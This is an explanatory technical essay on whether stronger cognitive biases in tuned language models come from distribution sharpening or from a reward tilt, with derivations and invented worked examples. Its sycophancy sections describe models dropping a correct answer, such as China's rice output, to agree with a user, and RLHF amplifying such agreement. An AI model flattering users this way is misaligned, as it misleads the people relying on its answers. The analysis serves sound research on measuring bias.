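# Which Bias Changes in Tuned Language Models Cannot Come from Distribution Sharpening

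## Base models, tuned models and how a bias is scored

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, longer stage, the model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. In the second, called fine-tuning or post-training, developers train it to follow instructions.

Psychologists have known for decades that people's choices shift with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a doctor quotes a survival rate or a death rate. They call these systematic inconsistencies cognitive biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran classic experiments of this kind on language models and reported that the biases were mostly stronger in tuned models than in base models. One explanation is that tuning added a bias. Another is distribution sharpening, in which tuning only strengthens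 leanings the model already had.

### What tuning does to a base model

A base model is a language model that has gone through only the first stage of training. Its developers feed it text and adjust it to give more probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. The same opening words have many continuations in the training text. After "My favourite colour is", some writers put blue and others green, so a model that gave blue all the probability would do badly whenever the next word was green. The model does best when the probability it gives each continuation roughly matches how often writers use it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) defines a language model as something that takes an input and produces a distribution over completions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the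 ones before it.

A base model asked about two phones assigns probabilities to several possible continuations. It might give 0.5 to "Brand 1", 0.3 to "Brand 2", and the rest to text that does not answer, such as a further question. Researchers can draw an answer at random according to these probabilities or take the top choice, the option with the highest probability.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web text is a different task from doing what a user asks. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its recipe is old by now, but the steps in tuning are easy to see in it.

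Instruction tuning comes first. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model was trained on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a chosen kind of text. Other developers have used standard language tasks, such as translation or question answering, with an instruction before each.

The next stage is preference optimization, in this case by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. The language model then answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted probability towards answers with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure fits the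 model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

A tuned model is a base model after instruction tuning, preference optimization or both. Developers have since added other sources of reward, and some use AI judges in place of human raters. Where a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) call reinforcement learning on such task rewards a central part of current training. A choice between two phones has no checkable answer, so any reward for it has to come from the judgement of a person or a model.

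### Entropy and log-odds

Two numbers describe a distribution over answers well enough for most of what follows. In an invented example, a base model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B a probability of 0.4.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add the results and change the sign:

H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

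Entropy is highest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when a model splits evenly between two options, and it is zero when the model always answers A. If the probabilities after tuning are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33, so the tuned model favors one option much more strongly.

Log-odds, written ℓ, measure which way the model leans and how strongly. They are the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's:

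ℓ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 before tuning, and ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 after it

Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and negative log-odds mean B is more likely. Entropy does not show which option has the higher probability. If tuning had moved the model to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the entropy would have fallen to the same 0.33, but the log-odds would have been −2.20. A drop in entropy is therefore not evidence that tuning kept the base model's preference.

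Log-odds also stretch the ends of the probability scale. Adding 0.41 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but it raises 90% only to about 93%. Published bias scores are differences between percentages, so equal scores can correspond to quite different changes in log-odds.

### Control and treatment versions

A single answer is not enough to show a bias. A model that picks the more expensive phone may just give quality more weight than price. Researchers therefore write two versions of each question, identical except that the treatment version includes a cue they expect to cause the bias and the control version leaves it out. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) does this with pairs of templates for 30 biases. A language model fills the gaps in a template with details of a business situation, and where both templates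 have the same gap, the software copies the text from one to the other so that the shared details match.

The target option is the one that the cue should make more popular. Itzhak and colleagues define the bias score in terms of it:

bias score = share choosing the target in the treatment version − share choosing it in the control version

If a model picks the target in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions, the score is 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means a shift in the direction that human psychology predicts, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction.

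The "share" is the share of questions on which the model picks the target. Each question counts as one choice, however narrow the model's preference was. A model that picks the target 95% of the time in both versions scores zero, so a zero score does not mean that the model is indifferent, only that the cue did not change how often it picks the target. The control share also limits the score, since a model that already picks the target 70% of the time in the control version cannot score above 0.30.

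Some studies score bias differently. Malberg and colleagues have models answer on seven- or eleven-point scales, then divide the difference between the two answers by the larger of the two deviations. The result again lies between −1 and 1, but a score of 0.20 does not mean a shift of 20 percentage points.

### Five biases and a question for each

The decoy effect is a shift in preference toward one option when a similar but inferior option is added. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, the control version offers two phones. Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The treatment version adds a decoy, Brand 3, that is worse than Brand 2 on both price and quality but better than Brand 1 on quality, such as a phone at $440 with a rating of 50. Someone who preferred Brand 1 has no reason to change, because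 the new phone adds no information about the first two. A person or model showing the decoy effect switches to Brand 2, the target, because it looks good next to Brand 3. In other questions the decoy is paired with the cheaper product, and the researchers score the two arrangements separately, as Decoy Expensive and Decoy Cheaper.

The certainty effect is a preference for certain outcomes that goes beyond ordinary caution. In the control version, the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 (Option A) and a 25% chance of $3,000 (Option B). In the treatment version, A is an 80% chance of $4,000 and B is $3,000 for certain. People typically choose A in the control version and B in the treatment version, and a model with the bias does the same. A has the higher expected value in both versions, at $800 against $750 in the control and $3,200 against $3,000 in the treatment.

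The mistake is switching letters between the two versions, not taking the sure $3,000, which a cautious person may well prefer. The winning chances in the control version are those in the treatment version divided by four, so anyone who weighs outcomes in proportion to their probability should pick the same letter both times, however cautious they are about money.

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. The control version uses made-up words: all zint are thade, some thade are snaff things, therefore some zint are snaff things. This is invalid because the thade that are snaff things may not include any zint. The treatment version has the same invalid form but uses real objects: all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, therefore some diamonds are transparent. A reasoner with belief bias calls this valid because diamonds are often transparent.

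Itzhak and colleagues score belief bias with the correct answer as the target, using arguments in which belief and logic support the same answer. Their Belief Valid score compares valid arguments that have believable conclusions with valid arguments in made-up words. Belief Invalid does the same for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "All lizards are reptiles, some reptiles are snakes, therefore some lizards are snakes." A biased reasoner rejects this argument more often than the matching one in made-up words because its conclusion is unbelievable. Rejecting it is correct, so a positive score here measures the extra correct answers that came from believability.

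The framing effect is a change in choice when only the wording changes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a medical treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". The two descriptions are equivalent, but a person or model showing the effect favours the treatment when the survival rate is given.

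Another version of the framing test involves risk. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem of 1981, 600 lives are at stake. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss wording, the safe programme is described as letting 400 people die. People tend to choose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. *CogBias* (2026) attributes this to people avoiding risk over gains and seeking it over losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) also presents a safe and a risky option in gain or loss wording. Neither wording is neutral, so calling one of them the control is a convention.

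Sycophancy differs from the other biases because it arises between a model and its user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one of their examples, the user asks which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the assistant correctly answers China. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a sycophantic model apologizes and changes its answer to India.

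In a cleaner pair of versions, the control asks a factual question plainly, and the treatment adds that the user thinks a particular wrong answer is correct. The target is that wrong answer. It matters that the answer is wrong because agreement is often appropriate, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) insist in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They reserve the word sycophancy for agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps only questions that every model under study first answers correctly, so that a change of answer after a challenge is a change for the worse.

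### Sharpening or an added preference

If a bias score goes up after tuning, then on the sharpening account, tuning concentrated probability on answers the base model already favoured. For example, a base model that slightly favoured the sure $3,000 might take it nearly every time after tuning. Mittal and colleagues describe sharpening as a model growing more confident in its existing preferences without acquiring new behaviour, though they go on to argue that sharpening cannot account for everything reinforcement learning does.

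The sharpening account comes from research on reasoning. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) endorses the view that sharpening dominates what reinforcement learning does to a model. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) discusses the claim that training amplifies the actions a base model prefers, whether they are right or wrong. Sharpening could therefore explain some biases too, because a process that ignores correctness would strengthen a mild bias as readily as a mild competence. Applying the account to biases is still an extrapolation, because problems with right answers are quite different from questions about phones and lotteries. Instruction tuning also need not sharpen a model at all. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can widen a model's range of outputs as well as narrow it.

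The other account is that tuning added a preference. For sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers may prefer ones that match their own opinions. The reward model learns this along with their other preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards agreement. Instruction data could add the other biases in a similar way, since it often contains human-written reasoning and decisions, as Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky observe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the grading criteria of AI judges as another possible source of the preference, and they regard the origin of sycophancy as unresolved.

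Both accounts can be true of the same model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even among equally correct answers. Familiar text is roughly the text to which a base model gives high probability, so training on a reward that reflects this preference encourages the model to sharpen its distribution. The preference comes from the raters, but it strengthens tendencies the model already had.

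The word "already" is also ambiguous. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky distinguish a latent bias, an internal pattern that the model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias in its answers. A latent bias might leave no trace in the base model's probabilities for a given question and appear only after tuning. Such a bias would originate in the base model, but sharpening could not explain its appearance, because sharpening works on the probabilities the base model assigns.

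Where a developer should look for the source of a bias depends on whether tuning only sharpened the base model's distribution or added a new preference. If tuning only sharpened the distribution, the bias was already in the base model, and replacing the raters will not remove it, because any other tuning that concentrates the model's answers as much would bring it out again. If tuning added the preference, the developer should look in the tuning data or the reward, and can check which answers the raters favoured, rebalance the comparisons or rewrite the judge's criteria without changing the base model.

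## What pure sharpening predicts for a bias score

Tuning multiplies the base model's log-odds by a number in the sharpening account and adds a number to them in the reward-tilt account. This difference lets us work out which changes in a bias score sharpening could have caused.

### Two ways to change log-odds

Pure sharpening raises every base probability to the same power α, which is larger than 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

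p_tuned ∝ p_base^α

Here ∝ means "proportional to" and stands for the rescaling. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls α the sharpening exponent. At α = 1 the base distribution is unchanged. The earlier base model splits 0.6 to 0.4 between options A and B. With α = 2, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argued that if reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, then drawing answers from p_base^α should bring the same benefit without training. Their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the MATH500 mathematics problems. Mittal and colleagues later found that the method did worse than ordinary sampling on harder competition problems, where training on a task reward clearly helped.

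The rescaling factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. That leaves

ln(p_A^α / p_B^α) = α × ln(p_A / p_B) = αℓ

In the example, ℓ goes from 0.41 to 0.81.

A reward tilt multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the answer's reward r:

p_tuned ∝ p_base · exp(r/κ)

The number κ is the strength of the KL penalty. In preference optimization, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is κ times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the base probability. Training then tries to maximize

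average reward − κ × KL(tuned, base)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) showed that the best possible model for this objective is the tilted distribution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the tilted distribution p*, and let Z be the sum that rescales it. Then r = κ ln(p*/p_base) + κ ln Z. If this expression replaces r in the objective, the base probabilities cancel and what remains is

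κ ln Z − κ × KL(tuned, p*)

Training cannot change the first term. The second term is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the tuned distribution equals p*, so p* is the optimum.

For two options, the tilt adds Δr/κ to the log-odds of the first, where Δr is the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second. A reward gap of 1 with κ = 0.5 adds 2. This raises the first option's probability from 60% to 92% in one model, and from 40% to 83% in another. In the second model, the tilt changes which option is more likely, which sharpening never does.

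The meaning of β varies between papers. Mittal and colleagues use β for κ, as do *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* and most other papers, so a large β means that the tuned model stays close to the base. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for 1/κ, so a large β means a strong push towards reward.

Both changes can happen together. Mittal and colleagues study training in which the penalty pulls the model towards an already sharpened copy of the base, and the optimum is then

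p_tuned ∝ p_base^α · exp(r/κ)

with log-odds of

αℓ + Δr/κ

Real training runs stop before they reach an optimum, and many current recipes leave out the KL penalty, but the combined formula is still useful as a description. Its first term is the part of a model's new leaning that comes from its old leaning, and its second term is the part that does not depend on that old leaning.

The word "sharpening" also has looser meanings. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* uses it for training that concentrates probability on successful solutions the base model already finds readily. In the terms above, that is a reward tilt, because which answers gain probability depends on whether they succeed. If a base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, training on correctness raises the 30%, while pure sharpening with α = 2 lowers it to about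 16%. So the finding that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" in the looser sense is not evidence that tuned probabilities are powers of base probabilities.

### One question with two options

The results that follow are original. A few lines of algebra produce them from the two formulas, and the worked numbers are invented.

Suppose a question has a target option and one other option, and the answer is a single letter. The base model's log-odds for the target are ℓ_C in the control version and ℓ_T in the treatment version. The function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns log-odds back into a probability. On a single question, the share choosing the target is simply the target's probability, so the bias is

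σ(ℓ_T) − σ(ℓ_C) in the base model

σ(αℓ_T) − σ(αℓ_C) after pure sharpening

This assumes that α is the same in both versions.

Sharpening never changes the model's top choice, because αℓ always has the same sign as ℓ. In a study that records only the top choice on each question, sharpening therefore doesn't change the share of treatment questions or control questions on which the target is the top choice. A score built from these shares cannot change either, however strong the sharpening is and even if it is stronger on some questions than on others.

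If the base model picks each of two options half the time on a question, the model will still do so after any amount of sharpening. The log-odds between the options are zero, and multiplying them by α leaves them at zero.

Sharpening also preserves the sign of the bias. Because σ is strictly increasing and α is positive, σ(αℓ_T) − σ(αℓ_C) is positive exactly when ℓ_T is larger than ℓ_C. If the cue makes the target more likely in the base model, it also does so in the sharpened model.

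Pure sharpening also constrains the size of the bias, because the tuned score depends only on the two base log-odds and α, and tuning can change only α. The table shows the bias for three pairs of base log-odds.

| Base log-odds, control and treatment | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 | Limit for very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 1 |
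| 0 and 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

With log-odds of 0.2 and 0.8, the base model picks the target 55% of the time in the control version and 69% in the treatment version. At α = 3, these rise to 65% and 92%, and the bias almost doubles. At α = 10, they are 88% and nearly 100%. The treatment percentage can barely rise further while the control percentage is still rising, so the bias is smaller than in the base model. The largest bias that sharpening can produce here is about 0.27, when α is near 3.5.

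A lower bias score after tuning therefore doesn't show that tuning weakened the cue's effect. Between α = 1 and α = 10, the score fell even though the gap in log-odds between the two versions grew from 0.6 to 6.

The second row behaves differently because the base model leans away from the target in the control version and towards it in the treatment version. Sharpening pushes the two probabilities apart, so the bias climbs towards 1. Strong sharpening therefore makes a bias extreme if the cue moves the base model across 50%, and erases it otherwise. When both versions lean the same way, their sharpened probabilities stay on the same side of 50%, so the bias stays below 0.5 at every α. Sharpening alone could not produce a tuned score of 0.6 on such a question.

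### Three signatures

Each of these limits gives a way to catch a change that sharpening did not make.

Pure sharpening cannot create a bias that the base model lacked. If the base model's log-odds are the same in the control and treatment versions, they remain the same after multiplication by α, and the bias score stays at zero. Measured base scores are rarely exactly zero, so sharpening could have amplified a tiny initial leaning. We can check that explanation by calculating how much sharpening it needs. Say the base model picks the target 50% of the time in the control version and 51% in the treatment version, and the tuned model has a bias score of 0.29. Sharpening leaves the control version at 50%, so the treatment version has to reach 79%. Its log-odds must rise from 0.04 to 1.32, which takes an α of about 33.

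For comparison, *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* plots results for exponents from 1 to 16. An α of 33 would also drastically change the model's answers to other questions. Where the base model split 55 to 45, the sharpened model would give the favored answer 99.9% of the time, and a 60 to 40 split would become odds of roughly 650,000 to 1. If the tuned model still gives varied answers to ordinary questions, its α cannot be 33.

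The calculation is sensitive to measurement error in the base model's figures. If the true treatment figure were 55% rather than 51%, an α of about 6.6 would be enough. To claim that the base model lacked a bias, a researcher needs enough of its answers, or the probabilities themselves, to rule out a gap of that size.

The second signature is a reversed sign. If the cue made the target less popular in the base model but more popular in the tuned model, then ℓ_T − ℓ_C changed from negative to positive, and no positive α can do that. This is stronger evidence against pure sharpening than a bias that appears where the base model showed none, because a larger α only strengthens the base model's opposite leaning in log-odds.

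The remaining sign that a bias did not come from sharpening alone is that its size does not match the loss of entropy. Sharpening acts on every question, so the amount that explains the bias should also explain the loss of entropy on neutral questions, which contain no cue. Suppose that on neutral questions a base split of 60 to 40 typically becomes 80 to 20 after tuning. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and the log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.39, which makes α about 3.4. With that α, the base gap between 50% and 51% grows into a bias of only 0.03. If the measured bias is 0.29, sharpening accounts for about a tenth of it. Estimating α for a real model takes more care, but the comparison works the same way.

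*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, when asked to choose among options that should all be equally likely, gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some of these tasks the gap in log-odds was above 14. Pure sharpening could produce a gap of 14 with an α of about 6.4 if the base split were 90 to 10, about 35 if it were 60 to 40, and about 350 if it were 51 to 49. Without the base model's probabilities, we cannot tell which case applies, or whether tuning exaggerated an existing favourite or gave the model a new one.

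These three patterns can rule out pure sharpening as the full explanation of a change on a given question, though there are exceptions, such as when one option has several wordings or a score averages over many questions. The absence of these patterns does not prove that sharpening caused the change, because on any single question some value of Δr/κ lets a reward tilt produce the same tuned log-odds. The sharpening account becomes convincing only when one α fits many questions at once.

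### Questions that tell sharpening and tilt apart

Some questions are much better than others for separating the two accounts. A little calculus shows which. If p is the base probability of the target, a small change shifts it by approximately

p(1 − p) × ℓ for each unit added to α

p(1 − p) × Δr for each unit of tilt strength, 1/κ

Both shifts contain the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. Shapira and colleagues derive the same factor for reward tilts of any strength, and conclude that a base model will barely become more sycophantic if it is confident regardless of what the user thinks. The sharpening shift also contains the factor ℓ, which is zero when p is 50%. The table gives the size of each shift, with Δr set to 1.

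| Base probability of the target | Shift per unit of α | Shift per unit of tilt strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 82% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Slight sharpening has no effect on an evenly split question, where a slight tilt has its greatest effect. If the tuned model moves away from 50% on such a question, something other than sharpening caused the change. Slight sharpening has its largest effect when the base model favors one answer about 82% of the time, because the preference is clear but can still grow. Researchers should therefore use evenly split questions to detect added preferences and questions split about four to one to measure sharpening.

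These figures hold only for small changes. A strong tilt can reverse even a confident answer. If the base model assigns the target a probability of 1% and Δr/κ is 5, tuning raises it to 60%.

A preference added in tuning does not necessarily add bias, either. Subtracting the tuned log-odds of the control version from those of the treatment version gives

α(ℓ_T − ℓ_C) + (Δr_T − Δr_C)/κ

If the reward favours the target equally in both versions, the second term is zero. Suppose raters like high-quality products, and tuning adds 1 to the log-odds of the more expensive phone whether or not a decoy is present. The tuned model buys the expensive phone more often, but the decoy makes no more difference than before. The tilt adds bias only if it depends on the cue. If raters like agreement, for example, the reward favours it only in the treatment version, where the user states an opinion.

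This holds for the gap in log-odds, but a score in percentage points can still change. Suppose a base model picks the target 10% of the time in the control version and 14% in the treatment version, a bias of 0.04. A tilt that adds 2 to the log-odds in both versions raises these rates to 45% and 55%. The bias score rises to 0.10, although the cue's effect on the log-odds is unchanged. Anyone who reports a larger score after tuning should also report the log-odds gap.

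A cue can also change the strength of a tilt when the reward itself ignores the cue. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* analyses training that rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. The optimum is still a reward tilt, but the effective κ becomes

κ / (k(1 − p)^(k−1))

where p is now the tuned model's rate of success on that question. With k = 4, a question that the tuned model gets right half the time has an effective κ of 2κ. At a success rate of 90% it is 250κ, and the training hardly pushes at all. Belief bias questions do have right answers, and believable conclusions make some of them easier. Training of this kind would push harder on the made-up words than on the real objects, and so could shrink the bias without any reward for being unbiased.

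### Where sharpening can come from

The simplest source of sharpening is the sampling temperature τ, which involves no training. Sampling at temperature τ is equivalent to raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalizing, so for a one-letter answer, a temperature of 0.5 is pure sharpening with α = 2. For longer answers, Karan and Du prove that lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to raising the whole answer's probability to a power. In their example, one opening token leads to a single likely answer, and another leads to two answers that are each less likely but whose combined probability is higher. Sharpening whole answers favours the first opening token, while a low temperature favours the second.

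Training can sharpen a model with no raters involved. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study models that learn from their own judgement of their answers. They define sharpening broadly, as any process that moves a model towards answers about which it is more certain by some measure of its own. In the special case they analyse most closely, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its base probability. Putting r = ln p_base into the tilt formula gives

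p_base · exp(ln p_base / κ) = p_base^(1 + 1/κ)

which is pure sharpening with α = 1 + 1/κ. With κ = 0.5, for example, α is 3. Huang and colleagues also analyse a simpler recipe, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and then trains on the one it considers likeliest. That too favours likely answers, though the result is not an exact power of the base distribution.

Training a model hard on its own probabilities can teach it to give shorter answers, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to be less likely than short ones. Mittal and colleagues saw this when they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, for answers to which the original model gave high probability. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 63.5% when they stopped early and 19.6% at the end of training. When they held answer length fixed,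 it finished at 60.0%. Developers would notice a collapse like that, so a released model is unlikely to have gone through extreme sharpening of whole answers. Strong sharpening of one-letter answers remains possible, because they are all the same length.

Reinforcement learning may also sharpen a model because the model learns only from answers it has produced, and most of these were already likely under the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that an answer's base probability strongly affects how easily training can teach it. Even random rewards can improve performance if the prompts cover a narrow domain and the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. With a broad range of prompts, however, random rewards raised entropy and damaged the model's abilities. The paper also reports that a correct reward with frequent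 enough feedback can teach behaviour that was almost absent from the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee sharpening, and its effect depends heavily on the reward and the prompts.

Human raters are another source, because of the preference for familiar text described earlier. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward has two parts, the real merit of an answer and a bonus for familiar text. The logarithm of an answer's base probability measures familiarity, so that

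r = r_true + a · ln p_base

The weight a is zero if raters do not care about familiarity. (In the paper a is called α, κ is β, and the sharpening exponent is γ.) With this reward, the tilt formula becomes

p_base · exp(r_true/κ) · exp(a · ln p_base / κ) = p_base^(1 + a/κ) · exp(r_true/κ)

This is the combined form from earlier, with α = 1 + a/κ. The bonus for familiar text creates a reward gap proportional to the base model's leaning, ℓ. In log-odds, this adds aℓ/κ to ℓ, which is the same as multiplying ℓ by α. A preference that raters hold can therefore appear in the tuned model as sharpening. The effect is larger when κ is small, because a weak penalty lets training follow the reward further.

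If several answers have equal merit, the factor exp(r_true/κ) is the same for all of them, so only sharpening changes their relative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe familiarity as a tie-breaker in such cases. They have jokes and stories in mind, but the description also fits a choice between two reasonable phones. Raters with no opinion about the phones could still favour the answer that sounds more usual, and tuning would then strengthen any leaning the base model had. The argument is weaker for belief bias, where one answer is correct and raters may reward it for being correct.

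Zhang and colleagues estimated a using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how well the responses' probabilities under a base model predicted which one people rated more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

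That is good evidence that a is above zero in this dataset. It is less clear that people rewarded familiarity itself, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model may well give the clearer one a higher probability. The paper also looked at four other preference datasets, using five base models. The preferred response was the likelier one in 54% to 62% of pairs, but most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the likelier response may also have been the better answer. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

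The estimates also do not give a value for α. The fit used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. Suppose κ is 0.1. Putting a = 0.57 straight into 1 + a/κ gives an exponent of 6.7. But if raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for a 100-token answer is 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06, which is almost no sharpening. The two versions agree for one-letter answers, but HelpSteer's raters were not judging single letters, and nobody knows whether the same weight would apply.

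More data would not remove the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would include the raters' preference for conventional answers, because the reward model is supposed to learn that preference. A developer who finds that a bias grew through sharpening alone therefore still has a reason to examine the preference data. Removing the bonus for familiar text from the reward would lower α and return every bias that grew only through that bonus to its size in the base model.

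## How sharpening and measurement choices can imitate a signature

Pure sharpening cannot create a bias, reverse one, or enlarge one beyond what the loss of entropy allows. These limits hold for a single question with two options, one way of writing each answer, and the same α in the control and treatment versions. Few published scores meet every condition. When a condition fails, sharpening alone can produce a pattern that looks like a signature. Some measurement faults can do so even when the model has not changed. Unless a source is cited, the cases below are original and their numbers are invented.

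### Averages over many questions

Studies usually report a bias score averaged over a set of questions, so the average is the first thing to check. Two questions are enough to show the problem.

| | Base log-odds, control and treatment | Bias at α = 1 | Bias at α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Question 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.20 | just below 0 |
| Mean | | −0.07 | 0.38 |

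Sharpening reverses the sign of the mean bias without changing the sign on either question. Strong sharpening makes the bias on question 1 extreme, because the cue moves the base model's probability of the target across 50%. It also erases the negative bias on question 2, because the model favours the target in both versions. The mean reaches zero at an α of about 3.2.

Averaging can also seem to create a bias. If the log-odds on question 2 were 1.5 and 1.2, the two biases would cancel to a mean of zero in the base model, but the mean would be 0.23 at α = 10.

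Researchers can avoid this by checking, on each question, whether the gap in log-odds between treatment and control changed sign. For a single number, they can average the log-odds gaps instead of the percentages. Sharpening multiplies every gap by α, so it multiplies the average gap by α too. In the table, the average gap goes from −0.4 to −8 and stays negative. Both methods need the model's probabilities or many sampled answers per question, because a question on which all five samples agree has infinite estimated log-odds.

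A reader who has only the published mean can still look at how the study recorded answers. If it recorded the top choice from both models, sharpening alone cannot have changed the mean, because sharpening leaves every top choice the same.

### A third option

The extra option in a decoy question can also mislead. Suppose a base model gives these shares:

| | Target | Competitor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
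| Control | 45% | 55% | – |
| Treatment | 42% | 40% | 18% |

The bias score is −0.03, so the decoy appears to make the target slightly less popular. At α = 2 the score rises to +0.08. At α = 10 the target's share is 12% in the control version and 62% in the treatment version, and the score is about +0.50. It looks as if tuning reversed the bias.

The base model already had the decoy effect. The decoy drew 18% of the answers, taking 15 points from the competitor and only 3 from the target, so the target went from losing to the competitor to narrowly beating it. The score did not show this because it counts every decoy answer as a loss for the target. Sharpening removes the unpopular decoy, leaving only the target and the competitor to compare.

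Comparing the odds of choosing the target over the competitor solves the problem. The log odds are −0.20 in the control version and 0.05 in the treatment version, and sharpening multiplies both by α, so the difference stays positive. Among answers that chose one of the two original products, the target's share in the base model rises from 45% to 51%, a bias of +0.06 that sharpening enlarges to +0.50. Researchers should report the decoy's share separately, because choosing a phone that is worse on both price and quality is a different kind of mistake.

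Refusals and answers such as "either is fine" distort a score in the same way if a study counts them as choices against the target.

### Many wordings of one answer

Sharpening acts on strings of text, and a model can often write the same answer in several ways. Suppose it has ten ways of choosing the target, each with a probability of 6%, and one way of choosing the competitor, with a probability of 40%. The target is then the more probable answer, at 60%. With α = 2, the target's weight is 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the competitor's is 0.40² = 0.16, so the target's share falls to 18%. The model's preferred answer has changed, although the most probable string was the competitor's both before and after sharpening.

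A short derivation gives the general rule. If the target has total probability P and n equally likely wordings, its weight after sharpening is

n × (P/n)^α = P^α × n^(1−α)

If the competitor has m equally likely wordings, the log-odds of target against competitor become

αℓ − (α − 1) × ln(n/m)

where ℓ is the base log-odds between the two answers, with all wordings counted. The second term works like a tilt against the answer with more wordings. It moves evenly split questions away from 50% and can change the preferred answer, both of which sharpening cannot do to one-letter answers. (If the wordings are not equally likely, a smaller effective number replaces the count.)

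The sign of a bias is harder for sharpening to change. If the cue doesn't change the number of wordings, the second term is the same in the control and treatment versions and cancels out of the difference in log-odds. A reversal can happen only if the cue also changes the wordings. A user's stated opinion can do that, because the model can then agree by writing "Yes", "You're right" or "That's correct", none of which would make sense in the control version. Suppose the target has one wording at 50% in the control version and ten wordings at 6% each in the treatment version, while the competitor has one wording in both. The base model's bias is +0.10, and sharpening with α = 2 changes it to −0.32.

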